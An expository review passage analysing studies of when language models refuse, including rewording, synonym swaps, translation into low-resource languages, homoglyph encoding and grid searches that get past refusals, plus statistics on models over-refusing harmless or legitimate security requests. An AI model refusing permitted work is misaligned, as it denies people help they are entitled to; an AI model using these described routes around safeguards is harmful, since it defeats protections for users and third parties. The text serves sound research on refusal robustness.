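In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) started with 65 requests that OpenAI's GPT-4o refused and 66 that its GPT-4.1 refused, including requests for malicious software and for text used in ransomware attacks. Each request had 25 rewordings of five kinds: giving the model a role, changing the amount of detail, adding limits such as "high-level only", making the request hypothetical, and making it more abstract. The rewordings didn't depend on the model's earlier responses, so the test wasn't a search for weak points. Heverin labelled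 the responses by hand and counted any partial or full compliance as an escape from refusal.

With GPT-4o, 71 of 1,625 rewordings escaped refusal (4.37%), and with GPT-4.1, 87 of 1,649 did (5.28%). In most of these cases, the model complied fully. The share of requests with at least one escape was higher, at 27.7% for GPT-4o and 31.8% for GPT-4.1. Heverin concludes that testing each request only once overestimates safety.

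Any rare failure affects more requests as the number of tries goes up, so it helps to calculate what 25 tries should produce. Suppose every rewording of every request had the same independent 4.37% chance of escaping. The share of requests with at least one escape would then be

$$1-0.9563^{25}\approx 0.67,$$

or about 44 of the 65 requests to GPT-4o. The same calculation for GPT-4.1 gives 74%, or 49 of 66. The actual numbers were 18 and 21, less than half of what an even spread predicts.

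The escapes were concentrated in a minority of requests. The 18 affected requests to GPT-4o had about four escapes each, or 16% of their rewordings, while the other 47 had none in 1,175 rewordings. The pattern for GPT-4.1 was almost the same. At the average rate, getting an answer to a request would take about 23 random rewordings. The affected requests would take only about six, while 25 were not enough for many others.

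This fits a mixture of the two pictures of refusal. For these kinds of rewording, at least, most of the requests seem to lie well inside a basin, and a minority lie near an edge. But 25 refusals in a row are consistent with an escape rate of up to 11%, so some requests that look safe may have been refused every time by chance.

Heverin also measures the mixture of outcomes with an entropy:

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c,$$

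where $p_c$ is the share of responses with outcome $c$. It is 0 when all outcomes are the same and 1.585 bits when refusal, partial compliance and full compliance are equally common. With all requests pooled, the entropy was 0.293 bits for GPT-4o and 0.346 for GPT-4.1. The difference comes mainly from partial answers, which made up 0.98% of GPT-4o's responses and 1.70% of GPT-4.1's.

The pooled entropy depends only on the three overall percentages, so it would be the same if the escapes were spread evenly across requests. Calculating entropy separately for each request is more informative. A request with 25 refusals has an entropy of 0, while one with 21 refusals and 4 full answers has an entropy of 0.63 bits. The median entropy per request was 0 for both models. The refusal rate is still needed to interpret these values, because a request that always gets full compliance also has an entropy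 of 0.

The escape rate differed widely between types of requested output:

| Output requested | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware text, such as a ransom note | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| Code that records a user's keystrokes | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| Other or mixed | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| Other malware code | 0% | 0% |

The kind of rewording mattered much less. Its association with the outcome (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1) was only 0.08 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-4.1. Heverin infers that refusal depends more on what users ask for than on how they phrase it. That is plausible, but the four types contain only about 65 requests in total, so one or two fragile requests could change a type's rate considerably.

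A more serious problem is that Heverin didn't resample the original wordings. A request with a 16% chance of compliance would produce about four escapes in 25 tries with no rewording, so the concentrated pattern could come from the instability band alone. In Larsen's data, with partial answers counted as compliance, 17.8% of prompts changed label without any rewording. The two studies used different models and requests, so one can't subtract this figure from Heverin's 28% to 32%, but it suggests that repetition alone could explain a substantial part of the escapes.

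Some of the escapes may also be correct behaviour. A rewording that asks for a high-level description without usable instructions is less harmful, and a well-trained model might reasonably answer it.

### Replacing one word

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) ran an experiment with the missing controls in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They tested eight open models with up to 27 billion weights and sampled ten responses to every prompt. In harmless prompts that a model refused, they replaced one word with a synonym not associated with harm. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. As a control, they replaced a word that seemed to have little influence on refusal, and the rate changed by at most 2 points.

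A prompt chosen for a study because the model refused it may have been refused partly by chance. The model would then be less likely to refuse it on the next attempt, whatever the researchers changed. The control rules out a large effect of this kind, which would also appear when the researchers replaced the uninfluential word.

Replacing the influential word changes the prompt by the same edit distance as replacing the uninfluential one, so refusal is much steeper in some directions than in others. But these figures don't show the effect of a typical one-word edit, because Zhang and colleagues didn't pick either word at random. They found the influential one by deleting words and tracking a refusal-related signal inside the model. The 28-point figure is therefore closer to the largest effect of a single word than to the average.

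The choice of which word to replace mattered more than the choice of replacement. In a related test, replacing the influential word with a randomly chosen harmless synonym lowered refusal by 4 to 24 points, and picking the most favourable synonym lowered it by only another 2 to 8 points.

Harmful prompts showed the same sensitivity, but the influential word was usually the one that named the harm. For about a quarter of these prompts, no harmless-sounding synonym kept the meaning. For the rest, replacing the word lowered refusal by 8 to 23 points but raised the measured harmfulness of the responses by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of the lost refusals were apparently replaced by responses that weren't very harmful, so counting only refusals would overstate the danger of this edit.

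Zhang and colleagues also ran the test in the other direction. They inserted one harm-related word that had nothing to do with the request into each of 321 harmful prompts that the model Qwen3.5-4B refused at most 80% of the time. Refusal rose by 18 to 32 points, depending on where they put the word. When they asked the model about such a prompt in a separate chat, it could often identify the word that didn't belong. On 130 prompts that all eight models had answered, a word added at the end raised refusal by 10 to 49 points.

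These models clearly respond to vocabulary as well as meaning, since an irrelevant word would have almost no effect if refusal depended only on what a request means. The result might not hold for the largest commercial models, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test. All their prompts were in English, and they used language models rather than people to check that the synonyms kept the meaning.

### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

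Harmless requests are useful for studying the boundary between answering and refusing because the model should answer every wording. They also avoid the problem that rewording a harmful request can inadvertently make it safer.

In *EVOREFUSE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) report that Llama 3.1 8B refused to give a recipe for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode" with flavour, but complied when the cake was "bold" and could "burst" with flavour. It also refused a question about how to "bomb" a test at school but answered one about how to "fail" it. They estimated how strongly each word affected the model's output and found that the alarming words had the most influence, while words like "recipe" and "cake" had little. They call this shortcut learning, meaning that the model relies on a few conspicuous words and neglects the context.

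The pairs are hand-picked illustrations, so they don't show how common such flips are. The 582 prompts that accompany them don't show this either, because an automated search produced them by repeatedly altering requests and favouring the versions that Llama 3.1 8B was most likely to refuse. Llama 3.1 8B refused 65% of these prompts and Claude 3.5 refused 74%, compared with 13% and 19% for XSTest, a standard handwritten set of harmless prompts that sound unsafe. Claude's high rate shows that the triggers work on other models, but not how close an ordinary request is to a mistaken refusal.

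Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) use a less selective sample in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* They built ParaGuard, a dataset of about 10,000 prompts grouped into clusters of paraphrases, by taking 2,000 prompts from existing datasets and generating five variants of each with changes to words, tone or sentence structure. They kept a variant if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 to the original's, its text wasn't nearly identical to the original character by character, and automatic classifiers gave it a risk score between 0.30 and 0.70.

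Anonto and colleagues sent every prompt to nine models at temperature 0, with a fixed safety instruction, and divided the prompts into accepted and refused. For each refused prompt $r$, they found the five accepted prompts with the most similar embeddings. They then scored each pair of an accepted prompt $a$ and the refused prompt:

$$\mathrm{CS}(a,r)=0.4\,D+0.1\,P+0.5\,Q.$$

$D$ is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of corresponding tokens. $P$ is the average difference in the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens. $Q$ is the difference in perplexity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text.

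The confusion index is the score averaged over each refused prompt's five neighbours, then over all refused prompts. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts whose own five-neighbour average is at least 0.75. The confusion depth is the standard deviation of these per-prompt averages across all refused prompts.

| Model | Prompts refused | Confusion index | Confusion rate | Confusion depth |
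|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% | 0.028 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 0.748 | 47.9% | 0.029 |
| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% | 0.030 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 0.754 | 41.3% | 0.031 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 0.715 | 20.7% | 0.040 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% | 0.034 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% | 0.038 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% | 0.033 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 0.683 | 2.5% | 0.035 |

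Anonto and colleagues compare Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B, which refuse almost exactly the same share of prompts but have very different confusion rates, 40.9% for Mistral and 0.4% for Qwen. They conclude that Qwen refuses consistently while Mistral often contradicts itself.

The formula doesn't really support this conclusion. The clearest contradiction would be to accept one prompt and refuse an almost identical one, but such a pair scores close to 0 because all three terms measure how much the prompts differ. A high score could mean only that the nearest accepted prompt is quite different from the refused one. This is more likely because the search covers the whole collection, so the five nearest accepted prompts may not be paraphrases of the refused one.

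The hundredfold gap in confusion rates also exaggerates a small difference. The average index is 0.737 for Mistral 7B and 0.670 for Qwen 3 8B, and the threshold of 0.75 is just above Mistral's average. If the index followed a bell curve with the averages and standard deviations in the table, about 37% of Mistral's refused prompts and 1% of Qwen's would exceed the threshold. So the gap in confusion rates mostly reflects the difference in averages, which may come from the models' different token embeddings and perplexities.

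Anonto and colleagues also argue, based on a closer look at Mistral 7B, that refusals are most contradictory for low-risk prompts. Among close paraphrases, the confusion rate was 59.4% for low-risk prompts that shared many characters with the original and 27.8% for high-risk prompts that shared few. But low-risk prompts that shared few characters had a rate of 27.3%, so the difference follows character overlap rather than risk. The groups are also tiny, with about 32, 18 and 11 refused prompts respectively.

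The data have weaknesses too. The refusal labels came from an error-prone search for phrases such as "sorry" or "can't". The similarity threshold of 0.60 is loose and could well admit pairs like the questions about stopping and starting a kitchen fire. The risk filter deliberately left only ambiguous prompts, removing those that were clearly harmless or clearly harmful. In some clusters, a model may be right to accept one version and refuse another.

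The plain refusal rates are easier to interpret. On the same prompts, they range from 1.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62.2% for Llama 2 13B, so whether an ambiguous prompt falls inside the refusal region depends heavily on the model. A more direct measure of consistency would be the share of clusters in which a model accepts some paraphrases and refuses others. People would first need to check that the paraphrases in each cluster mean the same thing.

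### When an explanation makes refusal more likely

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 prompts from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, whereas the requests so far came from researchers or software. Every request was legitimate, but defenders and attackers use many of the same words. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

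Prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the others, a ratio of 2.72. The two groups consist of different prompts about different tasks, although Campbell and colleagues describe them as equivalent in meaning. A student analysing malware will use more of these words than one reading logs, and may also be asking for something more sensitive. The ratio therefore combines the effects of vocabulary and task.

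Campbell and colleagues also found that models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the user's authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of other prompts. To test whether the mention itself was responsible, they had a language model remove it and keep the technical request. Refusal fell to 13.7%. They suggest that a justification may signal that a topic is sensitive, or may resemble the false claims of authority that people use to get around refusals.

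This is better evidence than the keyword comparison because it compares versions of the same requests, but the test is small. The published rates imply that only a little over a hundred prompts mentioned authorisation, so the fall amounts to about ten refusals. Campbell and colleagues describe rewriting prompts that had been refused, and some of those would probably have been answered on a second try without rewriting. The highest refusal rate they report, 50% for prompts with both an alarming word and a mention of authorisation, seems to be based on about ten prompts.

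*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found a similar effect in small models answering questions about criminal law. Adding a prefix that invoked a lawyer or a supreme court increased refusals. To check whether the exact wording was responsible, the paper paraphrased the prefixes and repeated the test on 200 prompts from the category with the most refusals. With the lawyer prefix, Llama refused 11 prompts with one version and 12 with the other. Apertus refused 34 with the original and 57 with the paraphrase. Both versions produced refusal rates far above the rate without a prefix, so the claim of authority does seem to matter. But for Apertus, rewording alone changed the refusal rate by more than 11 percentage points.

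Campbell and colleagues also looked at how refusals are spread over embedding space by finding each prompt's ten nearest neighbours. For refused prompts, 32.7% of the neighbours were also refused, compared with 12.3% for accepted prompts. For a yes-or-no outcome, the difference between these rates, about 0.20, is roughly the correlation between neighbours. Refusals therefore cluster somewhat, but a prompt's neighbours are a poor guide to whether it will be refused.

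The true correlation is probably higher, because each prompt had only one response and the labels contained many errors. Software labelled the responses by searching for typical refusal phrases, and it agreed with human readers on only 80% of a sample of 200. It labelled 50% of the sample as refusals, while the readers labelled 35%. However, the neighbours are usually different requests, so part of the correlation reflects differences between tasks rather than wording.

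### Three wordings and one response each

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) provides a simple count of how often models refuse some wordings of a request but not others. The paper mainly tests whether models can predict their own refusals, but it also records whether they actually refused. The experiment used 300 requests, ranging from clearly safe to clearly harmful, each in its original wording and two paraphrases. Gondil calls a request a boundary case if the model refused between 20% and 80% of its wordings, which here means one or two of the three.

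GPT-5.2 treated paraphrases of the same request differently for 75 requests (25%), Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 for between 32 and 38 (11% to 13%), and Llama 3.1 405B for 18 (6%). Gondil attributes Llama's low count of these boundary cases to its tendency to predict that it will refuse, but boundary cases are defined by a model's actual responses, not its predictions. Llama may just have been more consistent on these requests.

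Gondil also notes that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and takes this as a sign that models rarely give mixed responses to the same request and that the transition from compliance to refusal is fairly sharp. But three responses can only give a refusal rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so that range would be empty even if a model refused at random half the time.

The counts are compatible with both a sharp boundary and a wide instability band. Suppose that wording has no effect, and that a request has the same compliance probability $\pi$ in all three versions. The chance of getting a mixture of refusals and answers is then

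$$1-\pi^3-(1-\pi)^3=3\pi(1-\pi),$$

which is 75% when $\pi$ is 0.5. If a third of the 300 requests were coin tosses like this and the rest were perfectly stable, about 75 would be boundary cases, exactly the number for GPT-5.2. But the same number would also result if 75 requests lay across a sharp boundary, with each wording always getting the same treatment.

Sampling ten responses to each wording, the number Zhang and colleagues collected, would distinguish between these explanations. If refusal is like a coin toss, every version of a boundary request would be refused about five times out of ten. If the boundary is sharp, some versions would never be refused and others would be refused all ten times.

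## Maps of larger regions of prompt space

A model may refuse every close variant of a request and still comply when the request is framed as fiction or translated into another language. Finding such failures requires testing prompts that are far from the original wording. One approach is to pick a few features of prompts, treat them as coordinates on a map, and test prompts from across the map.

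### How a grid map works

*Manifold of Failure* places each prompt in one cell of a 25 by 25 grid, based on a language model's scores for two features. Indirectness runs from 0 for a plain request to 1 for a highly metaphorical or hypothetical one. Claimed authority runs from 0 for none to 1 for an administrator or expert.

Two judge models then rate the tested model's response for ten kinds of harm, and the highest rating becomes the prompt's harm score, from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counts as unsafe.

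The search starts with 100 prompts and makes 15,000 more by varying the ones it has stored. When a new prompt lands in an occupied cell, the software keeps the higher-scoring one, so each filled cell ends up with the worst case found there. This method, MAP-Elites, is also common in robotics, where engineers use it to collect the best controller of each type.

The paper calls a connected group of unsafe cells a "basin". "Failure region" is a clearer name, since these basins are the opposite of refusal basins.

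### Three large maps and five small ones

| Model | Share of grid filled | Unsafe share of filled cells | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63.0% | 93.9% | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.3% | 64.3% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 72.3% | 0% | 0.47 |

Llama-3-8B's map is a high plateau with a few narrow safe channels. GPT-OSS-20B's map has safe and unsafe cells side by side, with most of the unsafe ones at low indirectness. GPT-5-Mini's map is almost flat, and its score never exceeds 0.50.

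The researchers also mapped five other models, with three runs per model and only 3,000 queries per run. These maps filled 19% to 28% of the grid. Dividing the average number of unsafe cells by the average number of filled cells gives about 84% for Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, 65% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 61% for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 59% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All five models reached peak scores above 0.97, so GPT-5-Mini is the exception, even among newer models.

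Some of the small maps are hard to reproduce. Mistral Large 3 averaged 146 unsafe cells, with a standard deviation of 77 between runs. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 85, with a standard deviation of 1.2.

### Why keeping the worst prompt exaggerates failure

A cell on these maps shows the worst result of many attempts, which can be very different from the typical result. The search on Llama-3-8B tested about 15,100 prompts and filled 394 cells, or 38 prompts per cell on average. Suppose that every prompt, wherever it was on the grid, had the same independent 7% chance of an unsafe response. The expected share of unsafe cells would be

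$$1-0.93^{38}\approx 0.94,$$

which matches the published map. For comparison, Larsen's figure for full compliance by the related Llama 3.1 8B was 5.9%. The real search didn't draw prompts independently, because it built new prompts from the worst ones so far, so 7% is not an estimate of the model's failure rate. But the map can't distinguish a model that nearly always fails from one that fails occasionally everywhere.

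Noise makes this worse. The models answered at temperature 0.7, so a prompt that usually gets a refusal can get one harmful answer by chance. Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in robotics in *Extract-QD Framework*. A sensor glitch can make a slow robot look like the fastest of its type, and the search then keeps it in place of a better one until another robot gets an even higher score. *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that controllers found by MAP-Elites did worse in repeat runs than their stored scores suggested.

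The remedy is to retest every stored prompt many times and redraw the map from the average scores. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls the result a corrected archive. A refusal study should also test ordinary prompts from each cell, chosen without looking at their scores, to measure the cell's typical compliance rate.

The unsafe share also depends on the search method. On GPT-OSS-20B, MAP-Elites found that 64.3% of filled cells were unsafe, compared with 18.5% for a different method with the same budget. The number of filled cells, which is the denominator, may also be biased. The published settings include an "empty-cell quality threshold" of 0.05. If this means that a prompt must score at least 0.05 to fill an empty cell, cells with only clean refusals stay empty and aren't counted. Unsafe cells make up 59% of the whole grid for Llama-3-8B and 23% for GPT-OSS-20B.

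### A ceiling of exactly 0.50

GPT-5-Mini's highest score was exactly 0.50 with every search method. One of the comparison methods also peaked at exactly 0.50 on GPT-OSS-20B, although MAP-Elites reached 1.0 on that model. The models' behaviour is unlikely to have produced the same round number each time, so it may be an artifact of the scoring.

Each judge gives a yes-or-no verdict and a confidence score, and the final score weights verdicts and confidence equally. If the confidence score measures certainty in the verdict rather than the likelihood of harm, a clear refusal gets 0 for the verdict and 1 for confidence, which averages to 0.50. Two judges that completely disagree could also produce a final score of 0.50.

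In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) mapped GPT-5-Mini again with a single judge, and the highest score was again exactly 0.50, so disagreement between judges is an unlikely cause. But the confidence explanation also has a problem, because some cells for GPT-OSS-20B scored close to 0, which a confident "safe" verdict wouldn't produce. The judges' separate outputs would identify the cause.

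A cell is unsafe only if it scores above 0.50, which is also GPT-5-Mini's ceiling, so the model has no unsafe cells even though its average score is 0.47. Most of its map lies between 0.39 and 0.50. With a threshold just below 0.39, nearly the whole map would be unsafe.

### What two axes leave out

Two prompts in the same cell share a degree of indirectness and a degree of claimed authority, but may have nothing else in common. The harm score is the maximum over ten categories, so one cell may hold a request for malware and the next a request for medical advice. An abrupt change between neighbouring cells could therefore come from a change of topic. On Bhatt and colleagues' map of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the steepest slope was 23.63 per unit of distance. Neighbouring cells are 0.04 apart, so the score changed by about 0.95 between two of them, almost its full range. This change could mark a sharp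 boundary of refusal, but it could equally come from two unrelated requests or from chance in a single sample.

Conversely, prompts that form a connected failure region on the grid may be far apart in wording and meaning, with many refused prompts between them. Projecting a space with many dimensions onto two can make scattered points look connected.

All three large maps have horizontal bands, where the score changes abruptly at certain levels of claimed authority. *Manifold of Failure* suggests that models have thresholds for recognising authority. A simpler explanation is that the model scoring the prompts tends to give round numbers. If it mostly gives multiples of 0.05, almost no prompts land in the four rows centred on 0.18, 0.38, 0.58 and 0.78, which contain no such multiple, so the search has little chance of finding a bad case there. On Llama-3-8B's map, the safe channels are at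 about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80, close to three of these rows.

### Can an input filter remove a failure region?

Developers can put a filter in front of a model to rewrite prompts before the model reads them. Bhatt and colleagues proved a limit on such filters, and *Manifold of Failure* applies it to the map of Llama-3-8B. Let $f(x)$ be the harm score of prompt $x$, $\tau$ the threshold, $Z$ the set of safe prompts with $f(x)<\tau$, and $D(x)$ the filter's rewritten version of $x$. The proof makes three assumptions:

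- The filter doesn't change safe prompts, so $D(x)=x$ for every $x$ in $Z$.
- The score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance.
- The filter stretches distances by a factor of at most $K$, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.

Take an unsafe prompt $x$ and let $z$ be the nearest point on the edge of the safe region. The score has no jumps, so $f(z)=\tau$. There are safe prompts as close to $z$ as one likes, and the filter leaves them all where they are. Since the filter has no jumps either, it must also leave $z$ in place, so $D(z)=z$. The third assumption then gives

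$$\mathrm{dist}(D(x),z)=\mathrm{dist}(D(x),D(z))\le K\,\mathrm{dist}(x,z).$$

The score at $D(x)$ can differ from the score at $z$ by at most $L$ times this distance. Therefore

$$f(D(x))\ge\tau-LK\,\mathrm{dist}(x,Z).$$

A filter of this kind can't push prompts that are near the boundary far below the threshold, and it can't improve $z$ at all. Bhatt and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, so the mathematics is sound. It is much less clear that the result limits real filters.

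*Manifold of Failure* estimates $L=6.75$ and tests three filters. One screens out prompts with high perplexity, one paraphrases every prompt, and one rewrites prompts according to written principles. The table shows the distance from the safe region at which the bound reaches 0 and what happened to the 370 cells that were unsafe without a filter. The distances and cell counts follow from the published figures.

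| Filter | $K$ | Distance where the bound reaches 0 | Unsafe cells with the filter | Original unsafe cells that stayed unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 21.39 | 0.003 | 310 | 76.5% |
| Paraphrasing | 22.95 | 0.003 | 283 | 70.0% |
| Rewriting by principles | 13.14 | 0.006 | 107 | 27.3% |

A score can't be negative, so any score satisfies the bound at distances beyond about 0.006. The paper reports no violations, but neighbouring cells in the grid are 0.04 apart, so no result could have violated the bound.

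The measured persistence is more informative and varies a lot. With the rewriting filter, only about a quarter of the original unsafe cells stayed unsafe. The filled share of the grid fell from 63.0% to 18.7%, and the total number of unsafe cells fell by about 70%. The paper instead emphasises that 91.5% of the filled cells were still unsafe, barely less than the original 93.9%. Some of the missing cells may be empty because the search failed to reach them, rather than because the filter made them safe.

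The bound also cannot be used to show that a prompt stays unsafe, because its value is always below the threshold for an unsafe prompt. Bhatt and colleagues have a separate theorem for that, which applies where the score rises away from the boundary faster than $\ell(K+1)$, where $\ell$ is the largest change in score per unit of distance that the filter's rewrites achieve. This condition is hard to meet unless the filter has little effect on the score. They tested the theorem on the GPT-3.5 Turbo map with a simulated filter that moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which the score falls fastest. After filtering, 68 of the 82 filled cells were unsafe, and the theorem had predicted three of them.

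They also simulated filters that move a prompt to a safer cell nearby without having to give similar prompts similar rewrites. The number of unsafe cells fell from 66 to 29 when a prompt could move up to three cells, to 3 with five cells, and to 0 with eight. The simulation only moved prompts on a grid, and a real filter would have to find wordings for those moves, but the results show how much depends on the assumption of continuity. An ordinary blocklist isn't continuous, since one word can decide whether it blocks a prompt. Bhatt and colleagues explicitly exclude such filters, checks on the model's output, and safety training from their result, so the theorem doesn't limit how large or solid a trained refusal region can be.

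### Other languages

Translation directly tests semantic depth. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, translated 385 harmful requests into 17 languages besides English. They also tried translating only the words that make the request harmful, writing the translation in a different script, and translating back and forth several times. They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature 0.

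With plain translation, Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of the requests in widely used languages such as Spanish and Chinese. It failed to refuse more than 70% on average in the two groups of languages with the least training data, and 100% in Yoruba. The next table shows, for each model, the share of combinations of language and change in which it mostly refused.

| Amount of training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Aya Expanse 8B |
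|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| Medium-high | 75% | 88% | 75% |
| Medium-low | 31% | 50% | 31% |

Ifebi and colleagues see a sharp transition between the second and third groups, and suggest that refusal has a threshold. They have little data to support this conclusion. The third group has four languages and four kinds of change, so 31% is only five of 16 combinations. The languages in this group also differ greatly. Plain translation got past Llama's refusal 15% of the time in Hindi, and past the other two models' refusal at least 95% of the time in Swahili. A jump between group averages doesn't show that prompt space has a thin boundary, because nobody has tested the prompts in between.

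The success rates may also overstate the harm. Ifebi and colleagues removed responses that were too short or in the wrong language, then counted every remaining response that wasn't a refusal as a success. A model that barely understands Yoruba may write fluent but useless text, which would count as a success even if it were harmless.

Low success rates are ambiguous too. For French in a partly Cyrillic script, the rate on Qwen and Aya was 0%. The models may have recognised the harmful requests, or they may refuse anything written that way. Ifebi and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart for every request and collected responses to it, but they calculated success rates only for the harmful requests.

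Some evidence suggests that both kinds of error increase together. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) tested vision-language models in ten languages. Outside the languages with the most training data, the models gave harmful answers slightly more often on average and refused more harmless requests. Whether they refused in those languages therefore depended less on whether the request was harmful.

### Encoded text and harmless twins

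Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, compared how often models refuse harmful and harmless requests in encoded text. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, replaced letters with similar-looking characters from other alphabets, and put each encoded request in a template that told the model about the encoding. They then measured the harm gap, which is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the refusal rate for harmless ones. A gap of 1 means that the model refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, and a gap of 0 means that it refuses both equally often.

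| Model | Plain: harmful | Plain: harmless | Plain: gap | Encoded: harmful | Encoded: harmless | Encoded: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 0.82 | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 0.81 | 91% | 30% | 0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 0.79 | 93% | 48% | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 0.37 | 91% | 63% | 0.28 |

On encoded text, Llama refused practically everything, while Qwen still answered most of the harmless requests. Llama's refusal region is extremely broad here, but this is not semantic depth, because its refusals no longer depend on what the request means. A test with only harmful requests would rate all four models as very safe on encoded text, with Llama slightly ahead. Mistral would look much safer with the encoding than without it.

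The template around an encoded request can itself cause refusals. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues put readable text inside the same template, Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests, up from 10% without the template. Qwen refused 12%, about the same as before. So Llama reacted mainly to the template, and Qwen to the characters. The choice of characters also matters. With a bold mathematical alphabet, Llama's gap was 0.18 instead of 0, and Qwen's was 0.77. Mistral refused every request in that alphabet, harmful or not, but it couldn't read the text.

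*Manifold of Failure* lacks this control. Its prompts all derive from harmful ones, so a model that refuses everything would get the same map, with no unsafe cells, as a model that refuses harmful prompts but answers harmless ones. Telling the two models apart would require harmless prompts in each cell with the same indirectness and claimed authority.

Testing harmless twins also reveals effects of training that testing harmful requests alone would miss. The developers of Tülu 3 released versions of the model from successive stages of its training, which let Zhang, Xu and colleagues compare them. From the first stage to the last, refusal of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change small enough to be chance. Refusal of encoded harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%, so the harm gap rose from 0.20 to 0.46. On plain text the gap rose by almost the same amount, from 0.55 to 0.80.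 The later training therefore made the model better at telling harmful from harmless requests in encoded text, but it remained about as far behind its performance on plain text as before.

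## Random changes and worst-case changes

Heverin's rewordings, which didn't depend on the model's responses, escaped refusal about 5% of the time, while the search in *Manifold of Failure* filled more than half of its grid for Llama-3-8B with unsafe cells. The two studies used different models and requests, but part of the gap comes from how they chose their prompts. A refusal basin can contain most random changes to a prompt even when a small, deliberately chosen change would escape it.

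### A flat boundary in many dimensions

The effect is easiest to calculate for points with continuous coordinates, such as activations. Suppose a point has 4,096 coordinates, as activations in a small open model typically do. A flat boundary separates refusal from compliance, and the point lies on the refusal side, at distance 1 from the boundary. A step of length 1 straight towards the boundary reaches it.

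A random step goes mostly sideways. Let $v$ be a random direction of length 1. The squares of its 4,096 coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/4,096. The part of $v$ that points towards or away from the boundary therefore has a typical size of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}}=\frac{1}{64}.$$

So a random step must be about 64 long to move the point a typical distance of 1 towards or away from the boundary. Even a step that long usually doesn't cross the boundary, because half of all random steps move the point away from it.

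| Length of random step | Chance of crossing the boundary |
|---|---|
| 10 | less than 1 in 10 billion |
| 20 | 0.07% |
| 32 | 2.3% |
| 64 | 16% |
| 128 | 31% |

A million random steps of length 10 would almost certainly all end in refusals, even though the boundary is at a distance of only 1.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a more general version for systems that sort inputs into classes. In their intermediate case, someone draws $m$ random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions and takes the shortest step combining them that crosses the boundary between classes. This step is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the shortest possible step in any direction. In 4,096 dimensions, the ratio is about 64 for a single random direction but only 10 for a combination of 41, so being able to combine random directions numbering just 1% of the dimensions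 removes most of the protection. The formula is only a rough guide for a single random direction, since some directions run almost parallel to the boundary.

The result also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. Fawzi and colleagues tested it on image-recognition networks, with $m$ between 1% and 100% of the dimensions. On average, the required step was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length. The same reasoning applies to random and chosen changes to a model's weights.

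### Why the calculation doesn't carry over to text

There are no intermediate points between two words, so 41 random edits cannot be combined in whatever proportions work best. The factor of 64 therefore has no direct equivalent in edits.

Random steps average to zero in the flat example, but random edits to a prompt may not. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) reports that random changes that preserve a prompt's meaning shift the average output of a model's internal modules. Such a shift could move many edited prompts in the same direction, towards the boundary or away from it.

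When Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita replaced single words, they found that a few changes mattered much more than the rest, and that pattern does carry over.

For text, counting neighbours makes more sense than measuring angles. Suppose a prompt has 20 words and each has 50 possible replacements. The prompt then has 1,000 neighbours that differ by one word. If exactly one of them gets past the refusal, the boundary is one edit away, but a random edit crosses it only 0.1% of the time.

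### How small chances accumulate

A low escape chance offers limited protection against repeated attempts. If each of $N$ independent variations escapes with probability $p$, they all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one escape is

$$1-(1-p)^N\approx 1-e^{-pN}.$$

With $p=0.1\%$, this is about 10% after 100 tries and 63% after 1,000.

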